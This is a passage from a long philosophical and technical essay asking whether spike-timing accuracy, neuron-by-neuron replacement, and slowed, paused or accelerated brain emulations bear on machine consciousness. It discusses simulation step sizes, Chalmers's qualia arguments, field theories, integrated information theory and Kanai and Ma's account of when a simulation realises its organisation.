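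SpiNNaker runs in real time with 1 ms steps but must slow down to use the shorter steps that faster dynamics need. *Real-time cortical simulation on neuromorphic hardware* reports that SpiNNaker ran this model 20 times slower than real time, compared with three times slower for NEST, and that their results agreed closely for both single neurons and the whole network.

The agreement is good evidence that neither system had a serious programming or rounding error of its own. It is weaker evidence that the step size was adequate, because two simulators that restrict spikes to the same time grid can distort synchrony in the same way and still agree.

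Simulations can also agree on average activity but differ in individual neurons. *Towards a Bio-Inspired Real-Time Neuromorphic Cerebellum* compared the same two systems on a model of the cerebellum, with 0.1 ms steps. In a test of a single cell type, firing rates differed by at most 1.2 spikes per second, but small arithmetic errors made the voltages drift apart over time.

### The largest simulations

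Simulations have since grown much larger. Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs*, simulated 230.4 million neurons and 2.59 trillion synapses on 1,024 graphics processors. They project from smaller runs that the European supercomputer JUPITER could hold 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, roughly the scale of the human cortex.

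Modeling neurons in more detail limits how many can be simulated. University of Electro-Communications' *One of World's Most Detailed Virtual Brain Simulations* (2025) describes a model of the whole mouse cortex run on Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer. The model has almost 10 million neurons, including their branches. The announcement gives the numbers of neurons, synapses and regions, but not the step size. A blog post, *Simulation of How Brain Works* (2025), reports that each simulated second took about 32 seconds to compute.

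| Simulation | Neurons | Synapses | Computing time per simulated second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch of cortex, NEST | About 80,000 | 0.3 billion | 3 s |
| Patch of cortex, SpiNNaker | About 80,000 | 0.3 billion | 20 s |
| 32 visual areas of macaque cortex, NEST on graphics processors | 4.13 million | 24.2 billion | 15 s |
| Whole mouse cortex, Fugaku | Almost 10 million, with branches | 26 billion | About 32 s |

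These speeds mean little without the step size. Pauli and colleagues describe 0.1 ms as the usual step in computational neuroscience. If the macaque model used it, the processors would spend 1.5 ms computing each step. Lengthening the step to 1 ms would cut the number of neuron updates by a factor of ten, although the work of delivering spikes would stay about the same. Anyone trying to reach real time therefore has a strong incentive to use a longer step.

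A simulation's size isn't evidence that its synchrony is accurate either. Golosio's largest network has random connections and is used to test how well the software scales. For the macaque model, Golosio and colleagues checked that their new software produced spike statistics compatible with those of the previous version. This is a good test of new code, but it wouldn't reveal an artefact that both versions shared.

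### A check that anyone can run

Testing a model for artificial synchrony doesn't require a supercomputer. NEST's *Artificial synchrony in discrete-time simulations* is a free script that runs Hansel's 128-neuron network with both grid-bound and precise spike times, and plots S for a range of connection strengths. For any other spiking model, a researcher can do the following:

1. Run the model with its normal step, then with half and a quarter of that step. Keep every delay the same in milliseconds, and use several random seeds for each step.
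2. Repeat the runs while shuffling the order in which the software updates neurons and handles simultaneous spikes.
3. Compare correlograms, which count how often one neuron's spikes fall at each time lag from another's. The bins should be at least as wide as the longest step, because narrower ones would show gaps caused by the grid.
4. Compare the frequency and strength of the population rhythms.

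In a chaotic network, the comparison has to be statistical. *Reproducible Neural Network Simulations* demonstrates such tests on two versions of Izhikevich's model. In the earlier example, spikes from neurons A and B coincide about 28 times a second, with a standard deviation of about three. Over 100 simulated seconds, the average has a standard error of about 0.3. If halving the time step changed the average from 28.0 to 27.8, the difference could easily be chance, but a fall to 26 would suggest that the time grid was affecting the result.

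The number of seeds matters too. When Pauli and colleagues ran their exact copy of Izhikevich's model 100 times, it settled into a 60 Hz rhythm in 87 runs and a 40 Hz rhythm in 13. Their more conventional version settled into 60 Hz in 14 runs and 40 Hz in 86. A researcher who ran the exact copy only five times would have had about a 50% chance of seeing only the 60 Hz rhythm.

If the results change with the time step, the trend can show what an accurate simulation would give. Suppose S is 0.30 with 0.2 ms steps, 0.24 with 0.1 ms and 0.21 with 0.05 ms. The change halves each time, as expected when the error is proportional to the step, so S should approach about 0.18 as the step shrinks. The model would have some real synchrony, but 40 per cent of what appeared at the longest step would be artificial. If the change doesn't shrink, even the shortest step is too long, or the software has another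 problem. If S falls towards the value for independent neurons, the synchrony came from the time grid and shouldn't count in the emulation's favour under any of the theories.

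## The neuron-replacement argument when only firing rates are kept

Solving a simulation's equations accurately does not settle whether the simulation is conscious. The best-known argument that a faithful copy of a brain would be conscious is a thought experiment in which a surgeon replaces the neurons one at a time.

### Replacing a brain cell by cell

The philosopher John Searle argued that running a program can't by itself give a machine understanding, because understanding depends on the causal powers of the brain's material. Pylyshyn (1980) replied in *The 'causal power' of machines* by imagining a person whose brain cells are gradually replaced with chips, each with the same input–output function as the cell it replaces. The person would keep talking as before, but Pylyshyn objected that, on Searle's view, they would eventually stop meaning anything by their words.

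David Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, defends the principle that any two systems with the same fine-grained functional organisation have the same experiences, whatever they are made of. A description of this organisation lists the system's components, the states each can be in, and how each component's state depends on the earlier states of the others and on outside input. It must be detailed enough to determine everything the system is disposed to do. For a brain, Chalmers thinks the level of neurons is probably detailed enough, though a coarser one might work.

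Qualia are the felt qualities of experience, such as how red looks. The fading qualia argument has six steps:

1. Suppose that a silicon system has the same organisation as a conscious person but no experience.
2. A series of intermediate systems then connects the two, each with a few more neurons replaced. All of them share the person's organisation, because each chip affects its neighbours exactly as the old neuron did.
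3. Experience is present at one end of the series and absent at the other, so it either vanishes at a single step or fades gradually.
4. Vanishing at a single step would require a discontinuity in the laws of nature unlike any known.
5. If experience fades, someone partway along, whom Chalmers calls Joe, sees tepid pink where the original person saw bright red. Joe still says and judges that he sees bright red, because his organisation hasn't changed.
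6. It is very implausible that a rational, attentive person could be so wrong about his own experience, so the supposition in step 1 is probably false.

This would show that the silicon system has experiences, but they might differ from the person's, a possibility the dancing qualia argument addresses. Suppose the silicon system sees blue where the person sees red. Somewhere in the series, two systems must differ in no more than a tenth of their parts and yet have noticeably different experiences. The surgeon builds a silicon version of that tenth, installs it beside the person's own circuit and adds a switch between them. Flipping the switch back and forth would make the apple on the desk look red, then blue, but the person would notice nothing, because the organisation stays the same. Chalmers finds this even harder to accept than Joe's mistake. He presents both arguments as evidence of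 plausibility, not conclusive proof.

Both arguments depend on the condition in step 2 that each chip has the right effect on its neighbours. Searle suggested that the patient might instead become gradually paralysed as the chips went in. Chalmers answered that this patient's organisation would have changed, so the principle would not apply.

### Chips that keep only the rate

Suppose the surgeon's chips preserve firing rates but not spike timing. Each chip measures how often its neighbours fire, calculates how often the original neuron would fire on average, and emits spikes at random moments at that average rate. Once the surgeon has replaced two connected neurons, their chips can send each other the rate as a number instead of spikes.

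In the earlier example, neurons A and B each fire 40 times a second, in step, and C fires only when their spikes arrive within 5 ms of each other. If the surgeon replaces A with a chip that keeps only A's firing rate, the chip still fires 40 times a second, but C's rate drops to about 13, the rate calculated earlier for random inputs. The neurons that C contacts then receive different input too, even though C itself was not replaced.

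The chip for A fires at the right rate but doesn't affect its neighbour as the original neuron did, so step 2 fails. C's dependence on the relative timing of A and B was part of the brain's organisation, and no rule stated only in average rates can express it. The argument therefore doesn't show whether experience would survive the operation. The designers could restore C's firing with the extra alignment signal suggested earlier, but the chips would then be transmitting timing information in another form.

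### A circuit that only counts spikes

Other neurons might be insensitive to spike timing. Suppose that neuron D adds up its input from 100 neurons over 200 ms and fires in proportion to the total. If each of the 100 fires 40 times a second, D receives 800 spikes. If each spike has a 10 per cent chance of releasing neurotransmitter, the estimate for some synapses in the living cortex, D gets about 80 releases. Their number varies by 10.6 per cent even if the neurons fire with perfect regularity. Replacing the neurons with chips that fire at random moments, at the same average rate, would raise the variation to 11.2 per cent, which would hardly affect D's firing.

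If every cell in the brain were like D, the chips would preserve one another's firing, and a description of firing rates would be detailed enough to determine what the person was disposed to do. The replacement argument would then apply, and spike timing would seem unnecessary.

This is a problem for theories that treat synchrony as part of experience itself, as Ward's does. After the operation the gamma rhythm would be gone, so experience should be gone or greatly altered, yet the person would reason and talk as before. The theory also implies that partway through the operation the person would be like Joe. According to Godfrey-Smith's *Nervous Systems, Functionalism, and Artificial Minds* (2023), Ned Block considers replacement arguments question-begging because they assume that experience can't change while behaviour stays the same. Block has a point, but in this case his reply allows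 experience to depend on a pattern that makes no difference to any neuron, and so to anything the person thinks or remembers.

### When the rhythm fails partway

Real cortex probably contains cells of both kinds, and a rhythm that many neurons sustain together could survive the loss of a few. A model devised by the physicist Yoshiki Kuramoto shows how. Each neuron is an oscillator with its own preferred frequency, and the population's average rhythm pulls it into step. Chips that fire at random add nothing to that average, so if they make up a share p of the population, they weaken the pull by a factor of 1 − p. For a Lorentzian spread of preferred frequencies, the synchrony of the remaining neurons (the length of Z, described earlier) is

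$$|Z|=\sqrt{1-\frac{K_c}{K(1-p)}}$$

where K is the strength of the pull and K_c is the weakest pull that can sustain a rhythm. The table assumes that K starts at twice K_c.

| Neurons replaced | Synchrony of the remaining neurons | Strength of the population rhythm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.71 | 100% |
| 10% | 0.67 | 85% |
| 25% | 0.58 | 61% |
| 40% | 0.41 | 35% |
| 45% | 0.30 | 23% |
| 50% or more | 0 | 0% |

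Replacing a tenth of the neurons barely affects the others, but by the time half have been replaced, the remaining neurons have lost their rhythm too. No single replacement removes the rhythm, and each chip matches its neuron's firing rate as well as the one before.

In a real brain the rhythm might fail earlier or more abruptly. Inhibitory neurons make up only about a fifth of cortical cells, and if they set the rhythm's pace, replacing them alone might be enough to stop it. Some networks also have two stable states, and such a network might lose its rhythm when the surgeon replaced one more cell. A synchrony theorist could then hold that experience vanished at that step because the brain's activity had changed abruptly, without proposing any discontinuity in the laws of nature. Chalmers's objection to sudden disappearance concerns a brain whose organisation stays the same.

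### What the patient would say

Losing the rhythm should change the patient's reports if it affects the firing of the neurons that produce speech, but not otherwise. Suppose von der Malsburg was right about binding, and the patient sees a red horizontal bar and a green vertical one, superimposed so that location is no help in pairing the features. The patient could name both colours and both orientations but would have to guess which colour went with which orientation. Guessing would give about 50 correct answers in 100 trials, with a standard deviation of five, so a simple test would reveal the problem.

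Unlike Joe, this patient begins to mismatch colours and shapes. Chalmers accepts that experience can fade when functioning fades with it, as when someone falls asleep. He objects to the idea that experience could fade while functioning stays constant. This patient is therefore not a problem for a synchrony theory.

If the speech areas receive the same rates as before, the patient will say that nothing has changed. This is weaker evidence than the same words from Joe. Chalmers sets aside people with blindness denial, who insist that they can see, because their mechanisms for forming beliefs are impaired, whereas Joe's work perfectly. The patient's belief-forming mechanisms have lost their rhythm too, so they might not register a change in experience even if they still produce normal conversation. If the designers had also adjusted the chips until the conversation sounded right, the patient's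 reports would partly reflect those adjustments.

### Would the patient notice a change?

Van Heuveln, Dietrich and Oshima (1998) argue in *Let's Dance! The Equivocation in Chalmers' Dancing Qualia Argument* that Chalmers confuses a change of experience with an experience of change. Their patient, Bob, has a switch that connects either his own visual cortex or a silicon copy. With his own cortex he is "CarboBob", who sees an apple as red. With the copy he is "SiliBob", who sees it as blue. CarboBob and SiliBob have different experiences, but it doesn't follow that either one experiences the difference.

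They also argue that neither would notice a change. To notice one, Bob must compare the apple with his memory of it, and recalling how something looked probably uses some of the same machinery in the visual cortex as seeing it. SiliBob would therefore both see and remember a blue apple. They conclude only that this argument fails to support Chalmers's principle, not that the principle is false. In *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge*, Schwitzgebel (2010) also thinks that introspection could miss a real difference in such a case.

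If they are right, a patient saying that colours look as vivid as ever is poor evidence that rate-only chips preserve colour experience. A memory of red that ran on the same chips would have faded along with the experience of red on the screen, so the two would match. The objection doesn't affect the fading qualia argument, though, because Joe is wrong about how red looks to him now, and he doesn't need memory to make that mistake.

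As a partial defence, Chalmers argues that if experience depended on more than functional organisation, it might be changing all the time without anyone noticing, because the brain's molecular details change constantly. The same reasoning counts against a theory that ties experience to exact spike times, since these vary from moment to moment in any living brain. A rhythm or a typical number of coincident spikes can stay steady while individual spike times vary, so the reasoning doesn't count against a theory that requires one of those.

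### How much must a chip copy?

Rosa Cao questions whether a chip could meet the condition in step 2. In *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism* (2022), she argues that many kinds of brain activity besides all-or-nothing electrical signals play crucial roles. Some neurons release neurotransmitter from a single dendrite after a local spike that rarely affects the cell body, so the unit to copy may be smaller than a neuron. Nitric oxide spreads between cells without synapses, and non-neuronal cells called astrocytes help to regulate synapses. Speed matters too, because many mental states depend on the right temporal coupling between processes.

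Cao also counts a neuron's internal changes as part of its output, because they alter how it will respond later. This makes the case of neuron D harder to satisfy, because a chip that keeps only firing rates couldn't reproduce the timing-dependent learning described earlier. The chip might pass a one-second test but fail a month-long one. Cao allows that plasticity may matter less over a few hundred milliseconds, though it might still affect processes such as adaptation.

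As she acknowledges, her argument does not refute Chalmers's principle, since it concerns only whether other materials can have the brain's organisation. Mogensen notes in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument* that the principle could hold even if the laws of nature allowed only materials such as neurons and glia to realise the organisation that consciousness needs. Chalmers similarly says that if silicon couldn't perform a neuron's local function, no silicon system would share the brain's organisation, and the principle would imply nothing about whether silicon systems could be conscious.

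The difficulty is serious for anyone building an emulation, though. *From Simulating to Duplicating the Brain* quotes the philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta as saying that a perfect input–output equivalent of a neuron would have to be "something more like a duplicate". The paper itself defines duplication relative to a scientific model of the target, so a device might duplicate a neuron relative to a model of its firing rate but not relative to a model of its spike times. The builders would also have to justify their choice of model.

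Engineers have started to build realistic replacements. The Transmitter's *Artificial neurons may repair damaged cells and circuits* describes chips with silicon versions of ion channels, based on a model that predicted the responses of rat brainstem neurons with 94 to 97 per cent accuracy. These chips are much closer to neurons than rate-only chips would be, but we can't tell from the accuracy figure alone whether their errors would affect synchrony. Small timing errors could remove many close coincidences between spikes, even if a few missing spikes might do little harm.

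### Patterns that belong to the whole brain

Godfrey-Smith uses timing to argue against the idea of a perfect functional duplicate. If a process takes a millisecond longer, or two parallel processes are slightly less synchronous, the copy does something slightly different. He thinks functional similarity comes in degrees, so there is no answer to how exact the timing of a "perfect" duplicate must be. As the surgeon replaces more cells, small differences would accumulate, and experience might change a little at first and then a lot.

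He also conjectures that experience depends on two features of nervous systems together: the network of connections between cells, and large-scale dynamic patterns such as brain oscillations. These patterns are partly distinct from spikes because they come largely from ion movements too weak to trigger spikes. Part of his evidence comes from an experiment in which fruit flies saw two objects flickering at different rates. The flies' own brain rhythm, at 20 to 30 Hz, locked to the flicker of the object they attended to. When researchers made the smaller object more attractive by stimulating a reward circuit, the rhythm locked to that object instead. The experiment connects the rhythm with attention, but it doesn't show that flies have experiences or that the rhythm produces them.

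On this view, a surgeon who checked each chip separately could lose a property that no single neuron has, just as the rhythm in the table is lost. Chips that reproduced every spike might still omit the weaker ion movements, so the objection applies to event-abstracted emulations as well as rate-coded ones.

Functionalists can reply that the rhythm comes from the neurons' effects on each other and isn't an extra ingredient. In Brunel and Hakim's network, it arises because each neuron inhibits the others after a short delay. Chips that reproduced those effects at the right times would produce the rhythm without anyone programming it. If the weaker ion movements influence other cells, they belong to the organisation and the surgeon must copy them, just as Chalmers would replace glial cells if they turned out to matter. If they don't, a theory that requires them again implies someone like Joe.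 This is a good defence of the principle, but it doesn't cover a rate-only chip, which doesn't reproduce effects at the right times.

Block raised a different objection in conversation with Godfrey-Smith. Electric lights expose people to flicker at many frequencies, which might disturb the brain's oscillations, yet this has no obvious effect on experience. Godfrey-Smith concedes that this is a good question. The frequency-tagging experiments strengthen the objection, since participants still saw the flickering images. But flicker adds a rhythm to a brain that already has its own, so it can't show what would happen if the brain's own rhythms disappeared.

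Chalmers has answered the worry about small differences with a passage from *The Conscious Mind* (1996), which Godfrey-Smith discusses. Biological neurons are noisy, so even the original brain could have produced any of a range of results. A copy that stays within that range is as reliable as the brain itself. This answer works well for spiking chips with realistic jitter, but not for rate-only chips, which would produce far fewer coincidences between A and B than the brain's own variation allows.

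Godfrey-Smith replies that neurons change through their own activity, so comparing single operations misses differences that build up over time. Divergence alone can't count as a loss, because a brain restarted from the same state would also diverge from its first run. His reply is stronger if the differences all go in one direction, as they would if rate-only chips kept strengthening the wrong synapses.

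### A switch whose result nobody knows

Chalmers sees no point in installing his switch in a real person, because the patient would certainly report no change. If the chips reproduce only firing rates, the patient's report is uncertain. A surgeon could install two backup circuits, one that reproduces spike times to within the brain's own jitter and one that reproduces only rates, and switch between them while the patient matches colours to shapes.

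If the patient did the matching task correctly with the timed circuit but guessed with the rate-only one, the brain would need timing for that task, and the replacement argument would not apply to the rate-only circuit. If performance was the same with both, timing might be dispensable, or the patient's experience and memory might have faded together. The thought experiment favors the first explanation, because the second requires a rational person to be badly wrong about how things look at that moment. That reason is only as strong as the evidence that the patient's other abilities have survived.

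We can't predict from the thought experiment which result the surgeon would get. That depends on how many cortical cells resemble C and how many resemble D, and on whether spike timing changes the strength of their synapses. Experiments on animals could help to answer these questions without testimony about experience, since an animal can learn to match colours and shapes for a reward.

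## Slowed, accelerated and paused emulations

The surgeon's chips had to run at the brain's own speed because they exchanged signals with living neurons. An emulation of a whole brain does not have to. Its hardware might take an hour to compute one simulated second, finish a simulated day in a minute and a half, or pause. If consciousness needs synchrony, the spikes might have to coincide either in simulated time or in the machine's wall-clock time.

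### A gamma cycle that lasts 25 seconds

If one processor runs an event-abstracted emulation of 10,000 neurons at a thousandth of the brain's speed, a 40 Hz gamma cycle takes 25 seconds of wall-clock time and a 1 ms coincidence takes one second.

Inside the simulation, nothing has changed. Let k be the number of wall-clock seconds per simulated second, here 1,000. An integrate-and-fire neuron with voltage V, input I and time constant τ follows the first equation below in simulated time t, and the second in wall-clock time T:

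$$\tau\frac{dV}{dt}=-V+I,\qquad k\tau\frac{dV}{dT}=-V+I$$

When an emulation is slowed by a factor of k, the voltage follows the same path k times more slowly. A spike that comes Δt after the peak of a rhythm of frequency f has a phase of 2πfΔt, which doesn't change because slowing the emulation divides f by k and multiplies Δt by k. Vector strength, phase consistency and the number of coincidences per cycle also stay the same.

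| Simulated event | At a thousandth of the brain's speed | At the brain's speed | A thousand times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamma cycle at 40 Hz | 25 s | 25 ms | 25 µs |
| Neuron C's window for input from A and B | 5 s | 5 ms | 5 µs |
| Time between eye movements | About 4 minutes | 250 ms | 250 µs |
| One day | 2.7 years | 1 day | 86 s |

The physical events in the machine have a very different pattern. If each step covers 0.1 ms of simulated time, it takes 100 ms to compute, and the processor spends 10 µs on each neuron in turn. If A is first in the queue, B is last and both spike in the same step, the processor computes their spikes 100 ms apart. If the second neuron in the queue spikes one step later, its spike is computed only 20 µs after B's. The two spikes that are simultaneous in simulated time are therefore about 5,000 times further apart in physical time than the two that are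 not. Reordering the queue would change these gaps without changing the results, as long as no spike can affect another neuron within its own step.

### If only internal time counts

One view is that only the order of the spikes and the ratios between the intervals matter in the simulation. On this view, a person emulated at a thousandth of normal speed could have ordinary experiences. Everything the person might use as a clock, such as a simulated heartbeat or watch, would slow by the same factor, so they couldn't discover their speed without contact with the outside world.

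Pausing an emulation is more puzzling than slowing it or speeding it up. Campero, Shiller and colleagues (2025) ask in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* what happens if someone pauses a computation for 1,000 years in the middle of an experience. The experience might last the whole time, or the subject might feel nothing. If only internal time counts, the pause adds nothing to the experience and leaves no gap in it, because no simulated time passes. The emulation's state stays in memory during the pause but doesn't change, so presumably nobody is having an experience then.

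A slowed emulation also consists largely of short pauses. In the example, the processor works on each neuron for 10 µs in every 100 ms and leaves it idle for the other 99.99 per cent. Anyone who thinks that a long pause interrupts experience but a short one doesn't must explain why.

The fading qualia argument also gives some support to this view. Suppose operators gradually slow an emulation whose whole world is simulated. The emulated person says and remembers exactly what they would have at full speed. If their experience faded as the machine slowed, they would be as badly wrong about it as Chalmers's Joe. Someone who identifies experience with particular physical events could still reject the argument, as Block rejects replacement arguments generally.

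A defender of internal time should add that the earlier states must cause the later ones, because a printed list of spike times also preserves their order and ratios. Campero and colleagues make a similar comparison between an algorithm described on a wall and a computer running it, which seem to be different processes even if the steps are in the same order.

### A brain in separate laboratories

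Arnold Zuboff's 1981 short story *The Story of a Brain* explores what happens without that condition. Scientists keep a young man's brain in a bath and give him pleasant experiences by making its neurons fire in the right patterns. After a drunken watchman splits the brain into its two hemispheres, the scientists consider joining them by wire or radio, but signals would take slightly longer to cross, disturbing the pattern. Instead, they attach a programmed cartridge to each half, which supplies the impulses that would have come from the other.

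Neither half now affects the other, so the scientists see no reason to run them at the same time. One laboratory can play its half of an experience one day and another can play the other half the next. A sceptic named Cassander objects each time they drop one of the conditions that the halves be close together, affect each other and be synchronised. The others reply that the change could make no difference to either half.

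Ten centuries later, the neurons lie in billions of separate baths, each with its own attendant. One attendant realises that if none of these conditions matters, a single neuron of each type, firing once, would be enough for every possible experience. Such firings already happen in any living head, so all experiences would exist regardless of what particular brains do. This undermines the physiology that led the scientists to this conclusion.

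The story is a good argument that at least one of the conditions the scientists abandoned matters, but it doesn't establish which. A defender of the physical-time requirement can say it is synchronisation. However, the scientists gave up causal connection first, and after that only timing linked the two halves. A slowed emulation keeps the causal connection. If an experimenter silences neuron A in the emulation, C stops firing, whereas a cartridge would go on supplying the impulses that A would have sent. A defender of internal time can therefore object to the cartridges and still accept an emulation at any speed.

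Slowing an emulation also solves the delay problem that ruled out the wires. A signal takes roughly 100 ms to reach the other side of the Earth through optical fibre, but if the emulation runs at a thousandth of normal speed, only 0.1 ms of simulated time passes. Two halves of an emulated brain could therefore run on opposite sides of the planet and still exchange spikes on time.

### A world that keeps its own pace

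An emulation can run at any speed only if everything it interacts with runs at the same speed. If a person normally takes 200 ms to react to a ball, an emulation a thousand times slower would move its robot arm after 200 seconds. Even at 15 seconds per simulated second, the speed of the macaque cortex model, the reaction would take 3 seconds. To an emulation running a thousand times faster than normal, a visitor's half-second word would last more than eight minutes.

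Input from the outside world would also disturb synchrony inside the emulation. At a thousandth of normal speed, a light flickering at 40 Hz would reach the simulated eyes at 40,000 cycles per simulated second, and the emulated person would see a steady glow. A half-second word would last 0.5 ms of simulated time. Changing input keeps many cortical spikes on time, so an emulation with a live camera and microphone might have the wrong spike timing even if its equations and software were perfect. The operators could play it slowed-down recordings, but a recording can't respond to what the emulated person does.

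Timing also affects whether the emulation does the right thing. Dennett (1987), in *Fast Thinking*, his reply to Searle's argument against machine understanding, quotes the view Searle was attacking, that a suitably programmed computer "with the right inputs and outputs" would have a mind. If the task is to catch a ball, an output that arrives 200 seconds late isn't the right one. Campero and colleagues cite a similar argument by Ritchie and Klein that in real-time computing, correct timing is part of the task.

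Tests of AI models face the same choice of clock. *Realtime-Bench* (2026) describes virtual environments that keep running in wall-clock time while a model decides what to do, freeze until it acts, or advance by a fixed amount for each token (a word or part of one) it generates. If a token clock runs at 500 tokens per simulated second, a model that uses 1,000 tokens acts 2 simulated seconds late, however fast its hardware is. Similarly, an emulated person's thinking would take time in their virtual world, but the computer's speed wouldn't affect how much.

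### What physical simultaneity could add

If the physical-time requirement means only that spikes must be physical events within a few milliseconds of one another, it has odd consequences. The slowed emulation fails, because its processor computes spikes that are simultaneous in the simulation up to 100 ms apart. But a processor that spends 10 ns on each neuron would run the same emulation at the brain's speed and easily meet the requirement, because all the events in a step would fall within 0.1 ms. It would still compute one spike at a time. At a thousand times the brain's speed, the requirement would be much too easy to meet, because all the spikes from 3 simulated seconds, or 120 gamma cycles, would fall within 3 ms.

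Interleaving makes the problem worse. Shiller (2025), in *How many digital minds can dance on the streaming multiprocessors*, notes that clusters of graphics processors often interweave the computations for many chat responses, and asks what this would mean if those computations could produce consciousness. If a processor alternated between two emulated people, neuron by neuron, one person's neuron for red might spike 10 µs before the other person's neuron for horizontal, while the neurons for red and horizontal in the same person spiked 100 ms apart. A theory that bound features by coincidence in physical time would then bind one person's red to the other person's horizontal.

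A defender could require the spikes to affect a common target, C, as well as to coincide. But in the brain, A and B must fire within a few milliseconds of each other because the voltage that one spike adds to C leaks away in that time. In the emulation, the number that represents C's voltage stays in memory until the next update, whether that comes after a microsecond or a year. The window depends on how quickly the mechanism loses its charge, so it should lengthen when the mechanism slows.

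Under a more reasonable physical-time requirement, the window would scale with the machine's speed, but spikes that are simultaneous in the emulation would still have to overlap in physical time. A slowed machine with a separate circuit for each neuron could meet this requirement, but a single processor could not. Proponents would still have to explain why physical overlap matters when the effects are the same, and several theories offer an explanation.

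### Theories that need more than spikes

Electromagnetic field theories give the most direct reason to doubt that a spike-perfect emulation would be conscious. In *The Nature of Consciousness*, Pockett (2000) proposes that consciousness is identical with certain patterns in the electromagnetic field, spread over space and time. She accepts that neurons aren't necessary in principle, because the right patterns would be conscious "whatever generates them". A computer running the emulation wouldn't generate them, because the shape of its fields depends on the layout and activity of its chips. If the software also calculated the brain's field, the result would be numbers in memory.

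On Pockett's theory, engineers might do better to use those numbers to drive an array of electrodes that recreated the field. The emulation's speed would then matter because it would change the field's frequency. A 40 Hz pattern would become 0.04 Hz at a thousandth of the brain's speed and 40,000 Hz at a thousand times its speed, which is far above the 0 to 100 Hz range in which she looks for consciousness.

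According to Campero and colleagues, the field theorist Johnjoe McFadden has predicted that AI based on conventional computing will never be conscious. He argues that a field is a single entity, which would explain how colour, shape and place join into one experience. Campero and colleagues also cite Earl Miller's laboratory, which found that the neurons maintaining a memory vary from trial to trial. The laboratory takes this as a sign that the stable representation is in the electric field.

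That evidence doesn't single out the field, because a population's average activity can also stay stable while its members change, and a mean-field model could reproduce that average. If fields do alter spike timing, a spike-perfect emulation already includes the alterations in its spikes. The remaining claim, that experience consists of the field itself, is hard to test with brain recordings because the field and the neural activity that generates it always occur together.

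Borjan Milinkovic and Jaan Aru give a different reason in their theory of biological computationalism. Milinkovic's essay *A new theory of biological computation might explain consciousness* (Research in Estonia, 2026) attributes three properties to the brain's computation. This computation combines discrete events, such as spikes, with continuous changes in voltage, chemistry and fields. It has no clean division between software and hardware, so changing the physical details changes the computation. It is also shaped by the brain's limited energy supply. Milinkovic argues that brains "instantiate computation in physical time", whereas current AI largely simulates functions.

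A spike-perfect emulation on an ordinary computer would reproduce only the discrete events. A detailed biophysical emulation would also calculate the voltages, but it would still be software running on separate hardware. Milinkovic allows that new kinds of machine could compute in the right way without living tissue. He claims only that consciousness may require this organisation if it depends on this kind of computation.

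His argument for the condition is incomplete. He describes continuous fields and ion flows as the mechanism by which the brain integrates information and adapts in real time. This is a good reason to include them in an emulation if they affect what the brain does, but not yet a reason to think that an emulation would lack experience if it included their effects and integrated the same information in simulated time.

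*From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) argues more generally against simulation. It holds that computation always depends on an observer who maps physical states onto symbols, and that a more detailed simulation of a storm is no closer to being a storm. On this view, finer spike timing brings an emulation no closer to consciousness. The paper leaves open whether a machine with the right physical dynamics could be conscious.

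Under integrated information theory, the problem with ordinary computers is how their parts are connected, not that they are digital. Campero and colleagues explain that the software level of an emulation doesn't count, even though the computer passes through states that match the brain's, because every interaction between the simulated neurons passes through shared components such as the processor. Integrated information therefore stays low at all levels of description. They describe three circuits, each with three units, that count to eight in the same way. Because the units are connected differently, two of the circuits integrate information to different extents, and the third splits into separate parts.

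| Theory | Spike-perfect emulation on an ordinary computer | Slowed machine with a circuit for each neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Only internal time and causes matter | Could be conscious at any speed | Could be conscious |
| Pockett's field theory | Not conscious, because the field is wrong | Not conscious unless it also produces the right field at the right speed |
| Biological computationalism | Probably not conscious | Unclear, because the theory emphasises physical time |
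| Integrated information theory | No consciousness like the brain's | Could be conscious if its causal structure matches the brain's |

In the last three rows, better spike timing would not make an emulation on an ordinary computer conscious. Integrated information theory doesn't seem to impose a strict physical-time requirement, because running the emulation at the brain's speed wouldn't make it conscious, and slowing a machine with the right connections might not stop that machine from being conscious.

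### When a simulation has the organisation it simulates

Computational functionalism, the view that consciousness depends on computational organisation, may require rhythms. Campero and colleagues sort objections to digital consciousness by how much they exclude. They class the field theories and integrated information theory as claims that digital consciousness is impossible, and put objections based on physical time in the weakest group, because a functionalist could include timing in the definition of the computation. They also say that neural oscillations are compatible with computational functionalism, and cite machine-learning researchers who explain the richness of experience by the paths that a network's activity follows. This compatibility isn't evidence that simulated oscillations produce experience. It also applies only to rhythms that arise from the system's own dynamics, since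 a rhythm in an electromagnetic field might have no counterpart in the computation.

Kanai and Ma (2026) try to define when a simulation has such dynamics in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*. On their definition, a simulation *realises* a system's organisation if its physical states correspond to the system's states, change in the same way, and respond in the same way to outside input and to interventions on the internal parts. The states must also be real distinctions within the machine that affect what it does, not labels an observer has chosen.

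Their example is a system with two variables, x and y, and an input, each of which is 0 or 1. At every step, x takes y's old value and y takes x's old value, flipped if the input is 1. If the input stays at 0 and the system starts with x at 0 and y at 1, the two values swap at every step, so x alternates between 0 and 1. With steps of 12.5 ms, this is a 40 Hz rhythm. With steps of 12.5 seconds, the system follows the same rule and produces the same rhythm at a thousandth of the speed.

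A computer with one memory cell for x and another for y implements this system. If someone changes y to 1 while x is 1, both cells stay at 1 and the alternation stops. A device that plays back a recording of the alternation would carry on, much like Zuboff's cartridges. Kanai and Ma also reject an "unfolded" circuit, which has separate components for every step. It gives the right output, but no single part of it plays the role of y throughout.

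The same example shows how a single processor handles simultaneous events. The rule changes x and y together, but the processor has to write one before the other. If it wrote x first and then calculated y from the new x, both would be 1 after one step and the rhythm would stop. The software avoids this by keeping a copy of the old x, but between the two writes both cells briefly hold 1, a state that never occurs in the simulated system.

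A functionalist can ignore this intermediate state because the program never acts on it. Each step begins only when both values are ready, so the division into steps is a feature of the machine, not something an observer imposes. *From Maps to Metabolism* would count the division as one more interpretation. A supporter of integrated information theory could accept that the steps are real and still hold that the hardware's own units and timescale determine whether there is any experience.

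Kanai and Ma acknowledge that their definition doesn't settle this dispute, because one machine can have several real sets of states at different scales and they have no rule for deciding which matters for consciousness. They don't adopt integrated information theory's rule that only the scale with the highest Φ counts, so on their account an emulation might support experience at the scale of its simulated neurons, whatever is true of its transistors.

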